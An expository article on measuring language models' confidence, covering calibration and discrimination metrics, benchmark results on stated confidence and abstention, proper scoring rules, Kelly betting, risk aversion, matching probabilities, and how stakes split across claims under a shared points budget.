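# Budgeted betting as a way to elicit an AI system's confidence in its claims

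## What it means to measure a model's confidence

The fluency of a large language model's answer is a poor guide to how likely the answer is to be right. If a model names the year a bridge opened and has a 0.55 chance of being right, its answer will often be worded just as it would be if the chance were 0.95. A reader with time to check one answer in ten cannot tell from the wording which one to check. A program that uses the answer in the next step of a longer task has the same problem.

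The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a probability along with the answer. Once the truth is known, an experimenter can also score that probability with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula that gives the honest number the highest expected value. In budgeted betting, the model instead divides a limited stock of points among its own claims, so betting more on one leaves less for the others. This scarcity is meant to show differences in confidence that separately stated probabilities don't. To judge whether it does, one first needs to know what "confidence" means and how well the ordinary ways of measuring it already work.

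### Credence and its observable stand-ins

A *credence* is the probability an agent assigns to a claim being true. A person can hold a credence of 0.7 that it will rain without telling anyone. Experimenters cannot observe credences directly, so they measure stand-ins instead.

*Stated confidence*, also called verbal confidence, is the probability or confidence word that a model or person gives when asked. Measuring it in a model requires only text output, so the method works on any chatbot, including those whose internals are private.

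*Token-probability confidence* is calculated from the probabilities a language model computes as it generates text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An experimenter can use the product or an average of the answer's token probabilities as a measure of confidence. This requires access to the probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold. It also measures the probability of a particular wording, so the probability of a single answer can be split between "1932" and "in 1932".

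*Repeated sampling* measures confidence without access to the model's internals. The experimenter asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and counts how often the answers agree. This takes several times the computation of asking once, plus a rule for deciding when two answers match. It can also miss errors, because a model that has learned a false belief will repeat it. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew three extra answers to each of 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash made nine mistakes, and for four of them all three extra answers matched the original wrong answer. The same was true for two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight mistakes.

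### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate measures of how good a confidence signal is. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match the share of claims that prove true. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it puts at 0.8 are true. *Discrimination* is how well the signal separates true claims from false ones, whatever scale it uses.

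The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The experimenter sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence (0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on), takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{average confidence}_b - \text{share right}_b\,\bigr|$$

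Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. A result of zero is perfect, though the result depends somewhat on where the bin edges fall.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

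Four answers are enough to pull the two measures apart. Imagine that models X and Y give the same answers, two right and two wrong, with different confidence:

| Answer | Right? | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 3 | no | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 4 | no | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Model X gives a confidence of 0.50 for every answer and is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has no calibration error and no discrimination. Model Y has an average confidence of 0.945 and an accuracy of 0.50. All four of its answers fall in the top bin, so its ECE is 0.445, which is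 very poor. But its AUROC is 1, because both right answers have higher confidence than both wrong ones.

A user with a record of past answers would probably prefer Y, since they could learn to read 0.98 as "right" and 0.91 as "wrong". No relabelling of X's probabilities would separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. X scores 0.25 and Y scores 0.41. The score depends on both the level and the order of the probabilities, and here Y's bad level outweighs its perfect order. The distinction between level and order also matters for betting, because the way a model divides points among claims mostly carries information about order.

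### How good stated confidence is now

How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on how hard the questions are. On easy trivia, the match is good. The two models that Meyer and colleagues tested got 91% and 92% of the questions right. The confidence they gave along with their answers had an ECE of 0.029 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5, and an AUROC of 0.956 and 0.937. These figures are rough because there were so few mistakes to rank. They also depend on the researchers' hand check of the answer key, which found that seven answers marked wrong were right. Without that check, the models would have looked more overconfident than they were, because a right answer that the key wrongly rejects looks the same as a confident mistake.

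Research mathematics lies at the other end. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. The model assigned a probability to each and then tried them all. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or misstated, 87 remained. The stated probabilities averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for assigning 0.5 to every problem.

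The model ranked the problems much better than it estimated its chances of solving them. AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or higher, against five of the other 70. The ranking would have helped a mathematician decide where to use computing time, but the probabilities themselves would have been badly misleading. These results call for caution because there were only nine successes and some of the problems shared a proof strategy. The design also favours overconfidence because selecting problems that the model rates above 0.5 will pick out cases where its estimate happens to be too high. Finally, a forecast of success on a problem not yet attempted differs from confidence in an answer already given.

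*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a private set of 200 multiple-choice questions. These covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence will average a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, with most of its stated confidences either near 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. That was about level with the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly *under*confident on all four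 kinds of question. These models are now a generation or more old, but the spread among them is a reason not to assume that all language models share one bias.

Small open models are often overconfident. Wang and colleagues tested three models with roughly two to eight billion parameters on a set of mathematics problems, sampling ten answers per question from each. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and the values clustered on the same few high numbers even when the answer was wrong. A model that almost never gives a confidence below 0.5 cannot be calibrated on questions it mostly gets wrong.

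Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but the evidence is mixed on whether this makes their confidence more accurate. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but showed no clear further gain at high effort, where it was 0.121. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that the effect depends on how confidence is measured. Reasoning made token-probability confidence worse calibrated in most settings, and in one case the ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Agreement among repeated samples became better calibrated in all 16 pairings of model and data set that allowed a comparison. A likely explanation is that a finished chain of reasoning makes the next words highly predictable even when the reasoning is wrong, while a fresh sample can follow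 different reasoning.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Confidence also shows in whether a model answers at all. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, runs a factual quiz called AA-Omniscience in which a model may decline to answer. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 open-ended questions. The quiz's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

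The rates for leading models in the fall of 2026 differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late-October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Rates can also change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but probably on an earlier version of the quiz, so the 51% and the later 59% may not be comparable.

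Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions. The first answers 59% of the remaining 400 incorrectly and abstains on the other 164, so 236 of its 836 answers, or 28%, are wrong. The second answers only 4% of the remaining 400 incorrectly and abstains on the rest, so 16 of its 616 answers, or less than 3%, are wrong.

These rates don't measure calibration. A model might have an excellent sense of which of its answers are likely to be wrong and give them anyway, because its training never rewarded abstaining. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed often, yet had the second-highest accuracy on the quiz. Choosing whether to answer is a bet with only two possible stakes, everything or nothing, so it shows at most whether the model's credence was above or below some unknown threshold.

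### Betting from a limited stock

Budgeted betting allows more finely graded stakes. A *stake* is the amount put at risk on one claim, and the *budget* is the limited total that all stakes must come from. When wins and losses carry over to later bets, the budget is called a *bankroll*.

AI researchers also use the word "budget" for a limit on computation. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) uses "reasoning budget" to mean a cap on the number of tokens a model may use on intermediate steps before answering, from none to about 2,048. A betting budget instead limits how much the model can put at risk. The two limits are independent, so a model can have 100 points to bet whether it reasons for an hour or answers immediately.

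A budget limits a model's bets only if points bet on one answer can't also be bet on another. If a prompt asks "How many points out of 100 would you bet on this answer?" and offers a fresh 100 with every question, a bet of 90 on one answer takes nothing away from the next, and the reply may be no more than stated confidence on a scale of 0 to 100. A payoff used as the reward in training changes the model's parameters, making behaviour that earned points more likely, while a payoff described in a prompt is more text for the model to read and leaves the model itself unchanged.

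One example will serve throughout. A model has made four unrelated claims, and has 100 points to spread over them:

| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| A | 0.95 |
| B | 0.80 |
| C | 0.65 |
| D | 0.50 |

An honest model asked to state its confidence in the four claims would give 95, 80, 65 and 50 percent. It cannot stake those numbers from a budget of 100 points, because they add up to 290. It could shrink them in proportion, to about 33, 28, 22 and 17, put 25 on each claim, or put all 100 on claim A. Any of these might be sensible for a model with these credences, depending on how many points a winning stake returns and whether unstaked points are worth keeping.

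### Does a model have credences at all?

The example assumes that the model has a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.65 in claim C. Philosophers have questioned this assumption. *Are language models rational?* (2024) identifies the main obstacle. A language model's probabilities apply to the next token, whereas a credence applies to a whole proposition, which is closer to a complete sentence. Inferring credences from token probabilities therefore requires an argument. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, hold that researchers who ascribe credences to models mean it literally, and that such credences plausibly exist, though the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if models do have credences, the usual experimental techniques may fail to track them.

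A modest working definition of credence is enough for comparing scores with bets. A model has a credence of about 0.65 in a claim if some stable quantity near 0.65 predicts both the probability it states and the choices it makes, such as how much it stakes and whether it answers or abstains. This definition leaves open what, if anything, the model believes in a richer sense. It also makes having a credence a matter of degree, which experiments can address.

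The reports alone are only moderately stable. Meyer and colleagues held each answer fixed and asked for its probability again, once in a paraphrase and once as the chance of being *wrong*. The probabilities shifted by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of them shifted by 0.2 or more. Timing also mattered. DeepSeek Flash was well calibrated when it gave its confidence along with the answer, but when the researchers asked in a separate second call, its confidence averaged 0.776 for answers that were right 91% of the time. If the shifts from rewording are typical, the steps of 0.15 between the four claims should usually survive a change of wording, while a difference between 0.80 and 0.75 might well disappear. Choices are a harder test because a model's actions can differ from its reports, and where they do, there may be no single credence, in this sense, to measure with either a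 score or a bet.

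## Theory: what one score or one bet reveals

Suppose a model has a stable credence $p$ in a claim. An experimenter can try to learn $p$ by scoring a stated probability, or report, $r$, or by offering a bet. What either method reveals depends on the payoff formula. We consider each claim separately, with its own fresh points, and assume at first that the agent, whether a model or a person, cares only about its average payoff.

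### Scores that reward honesty

An obvious way to pay for a probability is in proportion to it, with $r$ points if the claim is true and $1-r$ if it is false. The expected payment is then

$$p\,r+(1-p)(1-r)=(1-p)+(2p-1)\,r$$

If $p$ is above 0.5, the factor $2p-1$ is positive, so a higher report earns more on average and the best report is 1. Claim C in the running example has a credence of 0.65. Reporting 0.65 earns 0.545 points on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.65. An agent with a credence of 0.51 would also do best by reporting 1.

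*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives a stranger example of the same fault. Someone draws one ball at random from an urn holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Each forecaster gives a probability for each colour, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between those probabilities and the outcomes, counted as 1 for the colour drawn and 0 for the others. A forecaster who gives each colour 1/3 gets a penalty of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn. A forecaster who gives every colour zero gets a penalty of only 1, even though those probabilities rule out every possible outcome.

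The Brier score squares the gap, which is enough to fix the problem. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The agent can't change the last term. The squared term is zero when $r=p$ and positive everywhere else, so only the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*.

The log score pays $\ln r$ if the claim is true and $\ln(1-r)$ if it is false. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, proves that it is proper by setting the derivative of the expected score, $p\ln r+(1-p)\ln(1-r)$, to zero:

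$$\frac{p}{r}-\frac{1-p}{1-r}=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r=p$$

The left-hand side falls steadily as $r$ rises, so this point is a maximum. For claim C, the three scores compare as follows:

| Report | Linear score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.693 |
| 0.65 | 0.545 | 0.228 | −0.647 |
| 0.80 | 0.590 | 0.250 | −0.708 |
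| 0.99 | 0.647 | 0.343 | −1.618 |

Under the Brier score, misreporting a probability by 0.05 worsens the score by only 0.0025 on average, so the incentive to get the second decimal place right is weak. The log score penalizes errors at the extremes much more heavily. A report of 1 for a claim that turns out false scores minus infinity, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that one such forecast can make the average over a whole data set infinite.

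### One bet at fixed odds

Suppose the agent instead stakes a share $s$ of its points on the claim at even odds. It gains $s$ if the claim is true and loses $s$ if it is false, so its expected gain is $(2p-1)s$. As with the linear score, which has the same factor $2p-1$, an agent that maximises expected points stakes all 100 whether the claim is A, B or C, although its credences are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65. For D, at 0.50, every stake is equally good.

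Changing the odds only moves the threshold. If a ticket costs $q$ points and pays 1 point if the claim is true, an agent with credence $p$ expects to earn $p-q$ per ticket. It should buy as many tickets as its budget allows when $p$ is above $q$, and none when $p$ is below $q$. One such bet therefore shows only whether the credence is above the price. An agent that stakes 40 of its 100 points has made a mistake or isn't maximising expected points, unless its credence happens to equal the price, so the 40 shouldn't be read as mild confidence.

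Stakes become informative when losing everything is much worse than losing half. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before anyone else, but with some transmission errors. Betting the whole bankroll on every game gives the highest expected wealth. With a 0.65 chance of winning each of ten even-odds bets, the gambler ends with an average of 13.8 times the starting sum. But that average comes entirely from the 1.3% chance of winning all ten bets and ending with 1,024 times the starting sum, since a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing.

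Kelly had the gambler bet a fixed share $s$ instead. Each win then multiplies the bankroll by $1+s$ and each loss multiplies it by $1-s$. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so over many bets the growth per bet settles at

$$p\ln(1+s)+(1-p)\ln(1-s)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p/(1+s)=(1-p)/(1-s)$, so $s=2p-1$. The Kelly stakes for the four claims are 90, 60, 30 and 0 points. An observer can invert the formula to get $p=(1+s)/2$ and recover each credence exactly. For credences below 0.5, the agent bets against the claim. The formula assumes that winnings are reinvested. On Kelly's account, a gambler who may bet one dollar a week and can't reinvest the winnings should bet the whole dollar.

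Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, give the version for tickets at price $q$. Spending a share $f$ of the bankroll buys $f/q$ tickets for each point in it, so the bankroll becomes $1-f+f/q$ times its old size if the claim is true and $1-f$ times if it is false. The expected logarithm is highest at

$$f=\frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

for any $p$ above $q$, and the observer can recover the credence as $p=q+f(1-q)$. At a price of 0.60, the agent would stake 87.5 points on claim A and 12.5 on claim C. It would buy nothing on D, and if it has no way to bet against the claim, the zero shows only that its credence is at most 0.60.

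When an agent with credence $p$ makes a Kelly bet at price $q$, its bankroll is multiplied by $p/q$ if the claim is true and by $(1-p)/(1-q)$ if it is false. The logarithm of that factor is the log score of the agent's credence minus the log score of the price. The growth of the agent's bankroll over a long series of bets therefore measures how much better its log score was than that of the prices.

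The stake reveals the credence only if the observer knows that the agent bets the full Kelly amount. Many gamblers bet a fixed fraction of it to reduce the swings. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that someone who bets a fraction $\lambda$ of the Kelly stake behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor with credence $\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q$. At even odds, the same 15-point stake could come from an agent with a credence of 0.65 that bets half the Kelly amount, or from a full Kelly bettor with a credence of 0.575.

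### A stake that is also a Brier score

An experimenter can also get a graded stake from an agent that simply maximises expected points, by charging for large stakes. Let the agent stake $s$ at even odds and pay a fee of $s^2/2$ whatever happens. The expected payoff is

$$(2p-1)\,s-\frac{s^2}{2}$$

and its maximum is at $s=2p-1$, the same as the Kelly stake. To see the link with scoring, turn the stake into a report by writing $r=(1+s)/2$. The payoffs become

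$$\text{if true: } s-\frac{s^2}{2}=\frac12-2(1-r)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{if false: } -s-\frac{s^2}{2}=\frac12-2r^2$$

In both cases the payoff is one half minus twice the Brier score. For claim C the best stake is 0.30, which pays 0.255 if the claim is true and −0.345 if it is false. Reporting 0.65 under the Brier score rescaled this way pays the same amounts. A negative $s$ is a bet against the claim and matches a report below 0.5.

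So an experiment that asks for a stake and charges this fee has the same incentives as one that asks for a probability and applies the Brier score. Any difference in the answers must come from how people or models respond to the wording, or from the arithmetic of turning a credence into a stake. Without the fee, or another rule that charges more for each additional point staked, the incentives are no longer the same and the agent goes back to staking everything or nothing.

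### Why every proper score is a bundle of bets

The fee makes the odds worse as the stake grows. When the agent has $s$ at stake, a tiny further stake gains $1-s$ per unit if the claim is true and loses $1+s$ per unit if it is false, so it breaks even at a credence of $(1+s)/2$. The agent should keep adding to its stake until this break-even point reaches its credence. A single bet is in effect a long series of very small bets at steadily worse odds, and the point where the agent stops shows its credence.

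A coarse version uses nine tickets on one claim, priced at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 points. Each pays 1 point if the claim is true. An agent with a credence of 0.65 should buy the six tickets priced at 0.6 or less and refuse the others, from which an observer learns that its credence is between 0.6 and 0.7. Each ticket is an all-or-nothing bet that shows only whether the credence is above or below its price. Together the nine locate the credence to within a tenth, and more closely spaced prices would narrow the range further.

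Every proper score has this structure, apart from some technical exceptions. According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), Shuford and colleagues first studied the result in 1966 and Schervish generalised it in 1989. Levinstein explains it through everyday decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose that acting on the claim is worthwhile only if its probability is above some threshold $q$. Someone who fails to act when the claim is true loses $1-q$, and someone who acts when it is false loses $q$. Now average these losses over all thresholds, giving each a weight $m(q)$ for how often it will come up and how much is at stake. The penalties for a report $r$ are

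$$\text{if true: }\int_r^1 (1-q)\,m(q)\,dq \qquad\qquad \text{if false: }\int_0^r q\,m(q)\,dq$$

With $m(q)=2$ everywhere, the integrals are $(1-r)^2$ and $r^2$, the Brier score. With $m(q)=1/(q(1-q))$, they are $-\ln r$ and $-\ln(1-r)$, the log score with its sign reversed. Exaggeration worsens the expected score because it leads to bad bets. An agent with a credence of 0.65 that reports 0.80 in effect buys every ticket priced between those numbers, each at an expected loss. Under the Brier weights, these losses add up to 0.0225. Before rounding, this equals the difference between the two reports' Brier scores in the table above.

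On this view, the choice of score depends on which decisions the probabilities will guide. The Brier score suits someone who expects all thresholds to matter equally. The log score gives the most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Levinstein's example is house insurance, where the amount an owner should pay depends on whether the chance of a fire is 0.01 or 0.0001. Levinstein adds that even the log score doesn't fit this case perfectly, since nobody's insurance decision depends on whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million.

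The statistician Leonard Savage described the same family of scores geometrically in 1971. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the idea using a curve that shows an honest agent's expected score at each credence. This curve is strictly convex for a strictly proper score, meaning that it bends upwards throughout. Reporting $r$ amounts to choosing the straight line that touches the curve at $r$. The line's height at 1 is the score if the claim is true, and its height at 0 is the score if the claim is false. Its height at $p$ is the expected score of an agent with credence $p$. The line lies below the curve everywhere except at $r$, so the agent maximizes its expected score only by reporting $p$.

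Each of those lines is a bet that pays one amount if the claim is true and another if it is false. In a blog post, Pruss (2014) gives a short general proof that any proper score is equivalent to letting the agent choose its favourite gamble from a menu, and that any menu with a best gamble for every credence yields a proper score. A single bet at fixed odds is also a menu, but it is less informative because it has so few options.

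### When points are not worth their face value

All of these proofs assume that the agent maximises expected points. Carvalho quotes Savage's caution that this may require utility to be linear in money. Savage thought this was presumably tolerable for moderate sums. But people often dislike risk even when sums are small, and there is no guarantee that a language model values each additional point described in a prompt equally.

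Take an agent that receives one point minus its Brier score and maximises the expected value of some utility function $u$. Let $u'$ be the extra value of one more point, which for a risk-averse agent falls as its points increase. The best report satisfies

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{u'(\text{points if true})}{u'(\text{points if false})}$$

When $r$ is above 0.5, the agent has more points if the claim is true, so an extra point is worth less to it in that case. The last fraction is therefore below 1, which pulls the report towards 0.5. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) proves that risk aversion has this effect under a broad class of proper scores for yes-or-no questions, and that greater risk aversion brings the report closer to 0.5.

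Loss aversion has a different effect because it puts a kink in the agent's utility at zero. In the stake form of the Brier score, staking nothing earns nothing, so any payoff below zero counts as a loss. If losses weigh $\lambda$ times as much as gains, the agent adds to its stake only while $p(1-s)$ exceeds $\lambda(1-p)(1+s)$. For a claim with a credence above one half, it stakes nothing unless $p$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Above that point, its stake corresponds to a report of $p/(p+\lambda(1-p))$.

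The table shows both effects for the four claims. The risk-averse agent has utility $-e^{-2x}$ for $x$ points, so it values a coin flip between one point and nothing at 0.28 points. The loss-averse agent gives losses twice the weight of gains.

| Claim | Credence | Report with risk aversion | Report with loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
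| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Risk aversion makes the reports miscalibrated here but preserves the order of the claims, so an observer who knew the utility function could recover the credences. Loss aversion destroys information because it turns every credence between 1/3 and 2/3 into a report of 0.50, and no later correction can separate claim C from claim D.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller find that reducing the payments brings reports closer to the truth under some utility functions, including the one in the table when combined with the log score, but has no effect under others, where risk aversion is constant relative to wealth.

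Another approach is to measure the distortion and correct for it. If an experimenter pays someone for reports on events with known chances, such as draws from numbered balls, the errors show how that person's reports differ from their credences. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-bayesians*, extended scoring rules to cover several modern theories of choice under risk and showed in an experiment that correction is feasible. An experimenter who already knows the utility function can instead build its inverse into the payments. Carvalho shows that this still fails for people who give probabilities distorted weights in their decisions, because their best report is then the distorted weight. One common formula for such weights is

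$$W(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

When $\gamma$ is 0.6, a credence of 0.95 produces a report of about 0.78, even though the payments fully account for utility.

### Matching probabilities

Economists have a method that avoids the utility function altogether. It has no settled name, but *matching probabilities* is a common one. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, trace it to Smith in 1961 and to an early implementation by Ducharme and Donnell in 1973. It goes like this:

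1. The experimenter names one prize, say €20, and one claim.
2. The participant states a number $r$ between 0 and 1.
3. The experimenter draws a number $x$ at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
4. If $x$ is at most $r$, the participant wins the prize if the claim is true.
5. If $x$ is above $r$, the participant instead gets a lottery that wins the same prize with probability $x$.

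A participant with a credence of 0.65 should want the lottery whenever its chance of winning is above 0.65, and the bet on the claim whenever it is below. Stating 0.65 gives exactly that. Stating 0.80 makes a difference only when $x$ falls between 0.65 and 0.80. The participant is then left with a 0.65 chance of winning instead of a lottery that averages 0.725. The overall chance of winning is

$$r\,p+\frac{1-r^2}{2}=\frac{1+p^2}{2}-\frac{(r-p)^2}{2}$$

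which is highest at $r=p$. The cost of a misreport is again quadratic, as with the Brier score, but the participant pays it in chances of winning instead of money.

Attitudes to risk therefore don't matter. There are only two possible results, the prize or nothing, and a higher chance of the prize is better than a lower one, however sharply a participant's utility curves between those results and however much they dislike losing. *Explaining the BDM* treats the method as a set of simple choices between the claim and a lottery, one for each value of $x$. The experimenter picks one of these choices at random to count. Sandroni and Shmaya describe a broader principle, in which an expert's chance of receiving the larger of two rewards depends on a proper score. This makes any suitable proper score, including Brier, usable when the expert's attitude to risk is unknown.

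The method still assumes that the participant has a definite credence and treats a 0.65 credence in the claim as interchangeable with a lottery that wins 65% of the time. Many people prefer known chances to unknown ones, so they would state too low a number. The prize must also be worth the same whether the claim is true or false, and whether it comes from the claim or the lottery. Finally, participants have to understand why honest answers give them the best chance of winning, which isn't obvious from the instructions. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compared stating a number with a "clock" version, in which the lottery's chance of winning rises until the participant switches to it. With enough naive participants, the clock version measured beliefs more accurately, partly because more people used the best strategy.

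### Whether a bet measures belief

A deeper objection to every method so far is that willingness to bet may depend on more than how likely a person thinks the claim is. If so, a stake doesn't measure belief alone. Benoît and colleagues quote the psychologists Heath and Tversky, who concluded that it would then be "exceedingly difficult – if not impossible" to infer beliefs from bets. In Heath and Tversky's experiments, people first gave the probability that their quiz answers were right, then chose between betting on an answer and betting on a lottery with that same probability. In subjects they knew well, they chose their own answers more often.

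Economists call this a preference for *control*, and Benoît and colleagues measured how far it distorts matching probabilities. They had about 600 students in Amsterdam and Munich estimate their chance of scoring in the top half on a logic quiz. One group used the standard procedure, in which the alternative to betting on the quiz was a random lottery. For the other group, the alternative paid only if the student had succeeded on a randomly chosen round of an earlier memory task. Both of this group's options were bets on their own skill, so a preference for such bets gave them no reason to inflate their estimates. The researchers adjusted the prizes so that both groups had the same financial reason to be honest.

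The average stated chance of being in the top half was 64.2% with the standard procedure and 54.5% with the new one. Since only half of the students can be in the top half, an accurate group would average 50%. At least 9.7 of the 14.2 points of apparent overconfidence came from something other than belief. In the researchers' model, a student with credence $p$ states about $1.18p$ because of control, plus an amount for the pleasure of saying something flattering. The new design doesn't remove that pleasure, so even 54.5% may be too high. The 18% figure relies on the assumption that winning through the quiz and winning through the memory task are equally satisfying.

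Control may matter even when the claim isn't about the person betting. Benoît and colleagues suggest that someone who puts the chance of rain at 80% has in effect predicted rain, and may prefer being paid for a correct prediction to winning a lottery. A model betting on its own answers is in a similar position, but experiments would have to show whether this biases its stakes.

Concern for reputation might lead a pundit to take a poor bet to look confident, or lead someone else to refuse a good one because betting in public seems undignified. Private bets for small sums reduce this problem, which also affects stated confidence. Benoît and colleagues cite an experiment by Ewers and Zimmermann in which people rated their quiz performance more highly when they had to say the rating aloud in front of others. With an unpaid statement, nothing offsets the urge to impress, while under a proper score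 or a matching-probability prize, exaggerating lowers the expected reward.

The value of money creates a problem that better incentives can't fix. Suppose the prize is worth $v_1$ to someone if the claim is true and $v_0$ if it is false. The matching-probability procedure then gives

$$r=\frac{p\,v_1}{p\,v_1+(1-p)\,v_0}$$

If the prize is worth half as much when the claim is true, a credence of 0.65 produces a report of 0.48. In the extreme case, a bet that the world will end, the winner has no use for the money. An observer who sees only the report can't tell a low credence from a low value of winning. For most claims, however, the prize is worth the same whether the claim is true or false, as when €20 is bet on whether a bridge opened in 1932 or 1933. The problem is therefore serious for claims about fires, illnesses and disasters but rarely arises for trivia or mathematics.

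A bias that affects all of an agent's claims in the same way may do little harm if someone only needs to know which claims to check first. Multiplying every credence by 1.18 raises the reports without changing their order, until they reach the ceiling of 1. Claims B, C and D would be reported as 0.94, 0.77 and 0.59, in the right order. But claim A would be reported as 1, and so would every other claim with a credence above about 0.85, so the reports would no longer rank the claims the agent is most sure of.

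## Theory: what changes when stakes come from a limited budget

When each claim has its own points, the best stake on a claim depends only on the agent's credence in it and the payoff. With a shared budget, points staked on one claim can't be staked on another, so the best stake also depends on the other claims. The running example has four claims, with credences of 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50, and a budget of 100 points, which is small enough to solve exactly. For now, we assume that the agent maximises its expected total payment, must spend the whole budget, and can bet on its claims but not against them.

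### Four ways to pay for 100 points

At even odds, a point staked on A gains 0.9 on average, compared with 0.6 on B, 0.3 on C and nothing on D. The hundredth point on A gains as much as the first, so the agent stakes all 100 there. If the experimenter caps the stake at 40 per claim, the agent stakes 40 each on A and B and the remaining 20 on C. An observer can then tell that C ranks below A and B and above D, but not whether the agent is surer of A or of B.

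A graded split needs a payment that grows more slowly than the stake. Suppose a right answer pays the square root of the points on it and a wrong answer pays nothing. With $b_i$ points on claim $i$, the expected payment is $\sum_i p_i\sqrt{b_i}$. At the best split, moving a point from one claim to another gains nothing, so the value of one more point, $p_i/(2\sqrt{b_i})$, is the same for all four claims, and the stakes are proportional to $p_i^2$. If a right answer instead pays the logarithm of its stake, the value of one more point is $p_i/b_i$, and the stakes are proportional to the credences themselves.

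| Claim | Credence | Linear | Linear, cap of 40 | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 100 | 40 | 41 | 33 |
| B | 0.80 | 0 | 40 | 29 | 28 |
| C | 0.65 | 0 | 20 | 19 | 22 |
| D | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 17 |

The last two columns belong to one family of payoffs. If a right answer earns $b^\beta$ for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the stakes are proportional to $p^{1/(1-\beta)}$. Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2019) derive the same formula for betting on a horse race in *Gambling and Rényi Divergence*. The square root is the case $\beta=1/2$, and the logarithm is the limit as $\beta$ approaches 0. At $\beta=0.9$, close to the linear payoff, the four stakes are 83, 15, 2 and 0.

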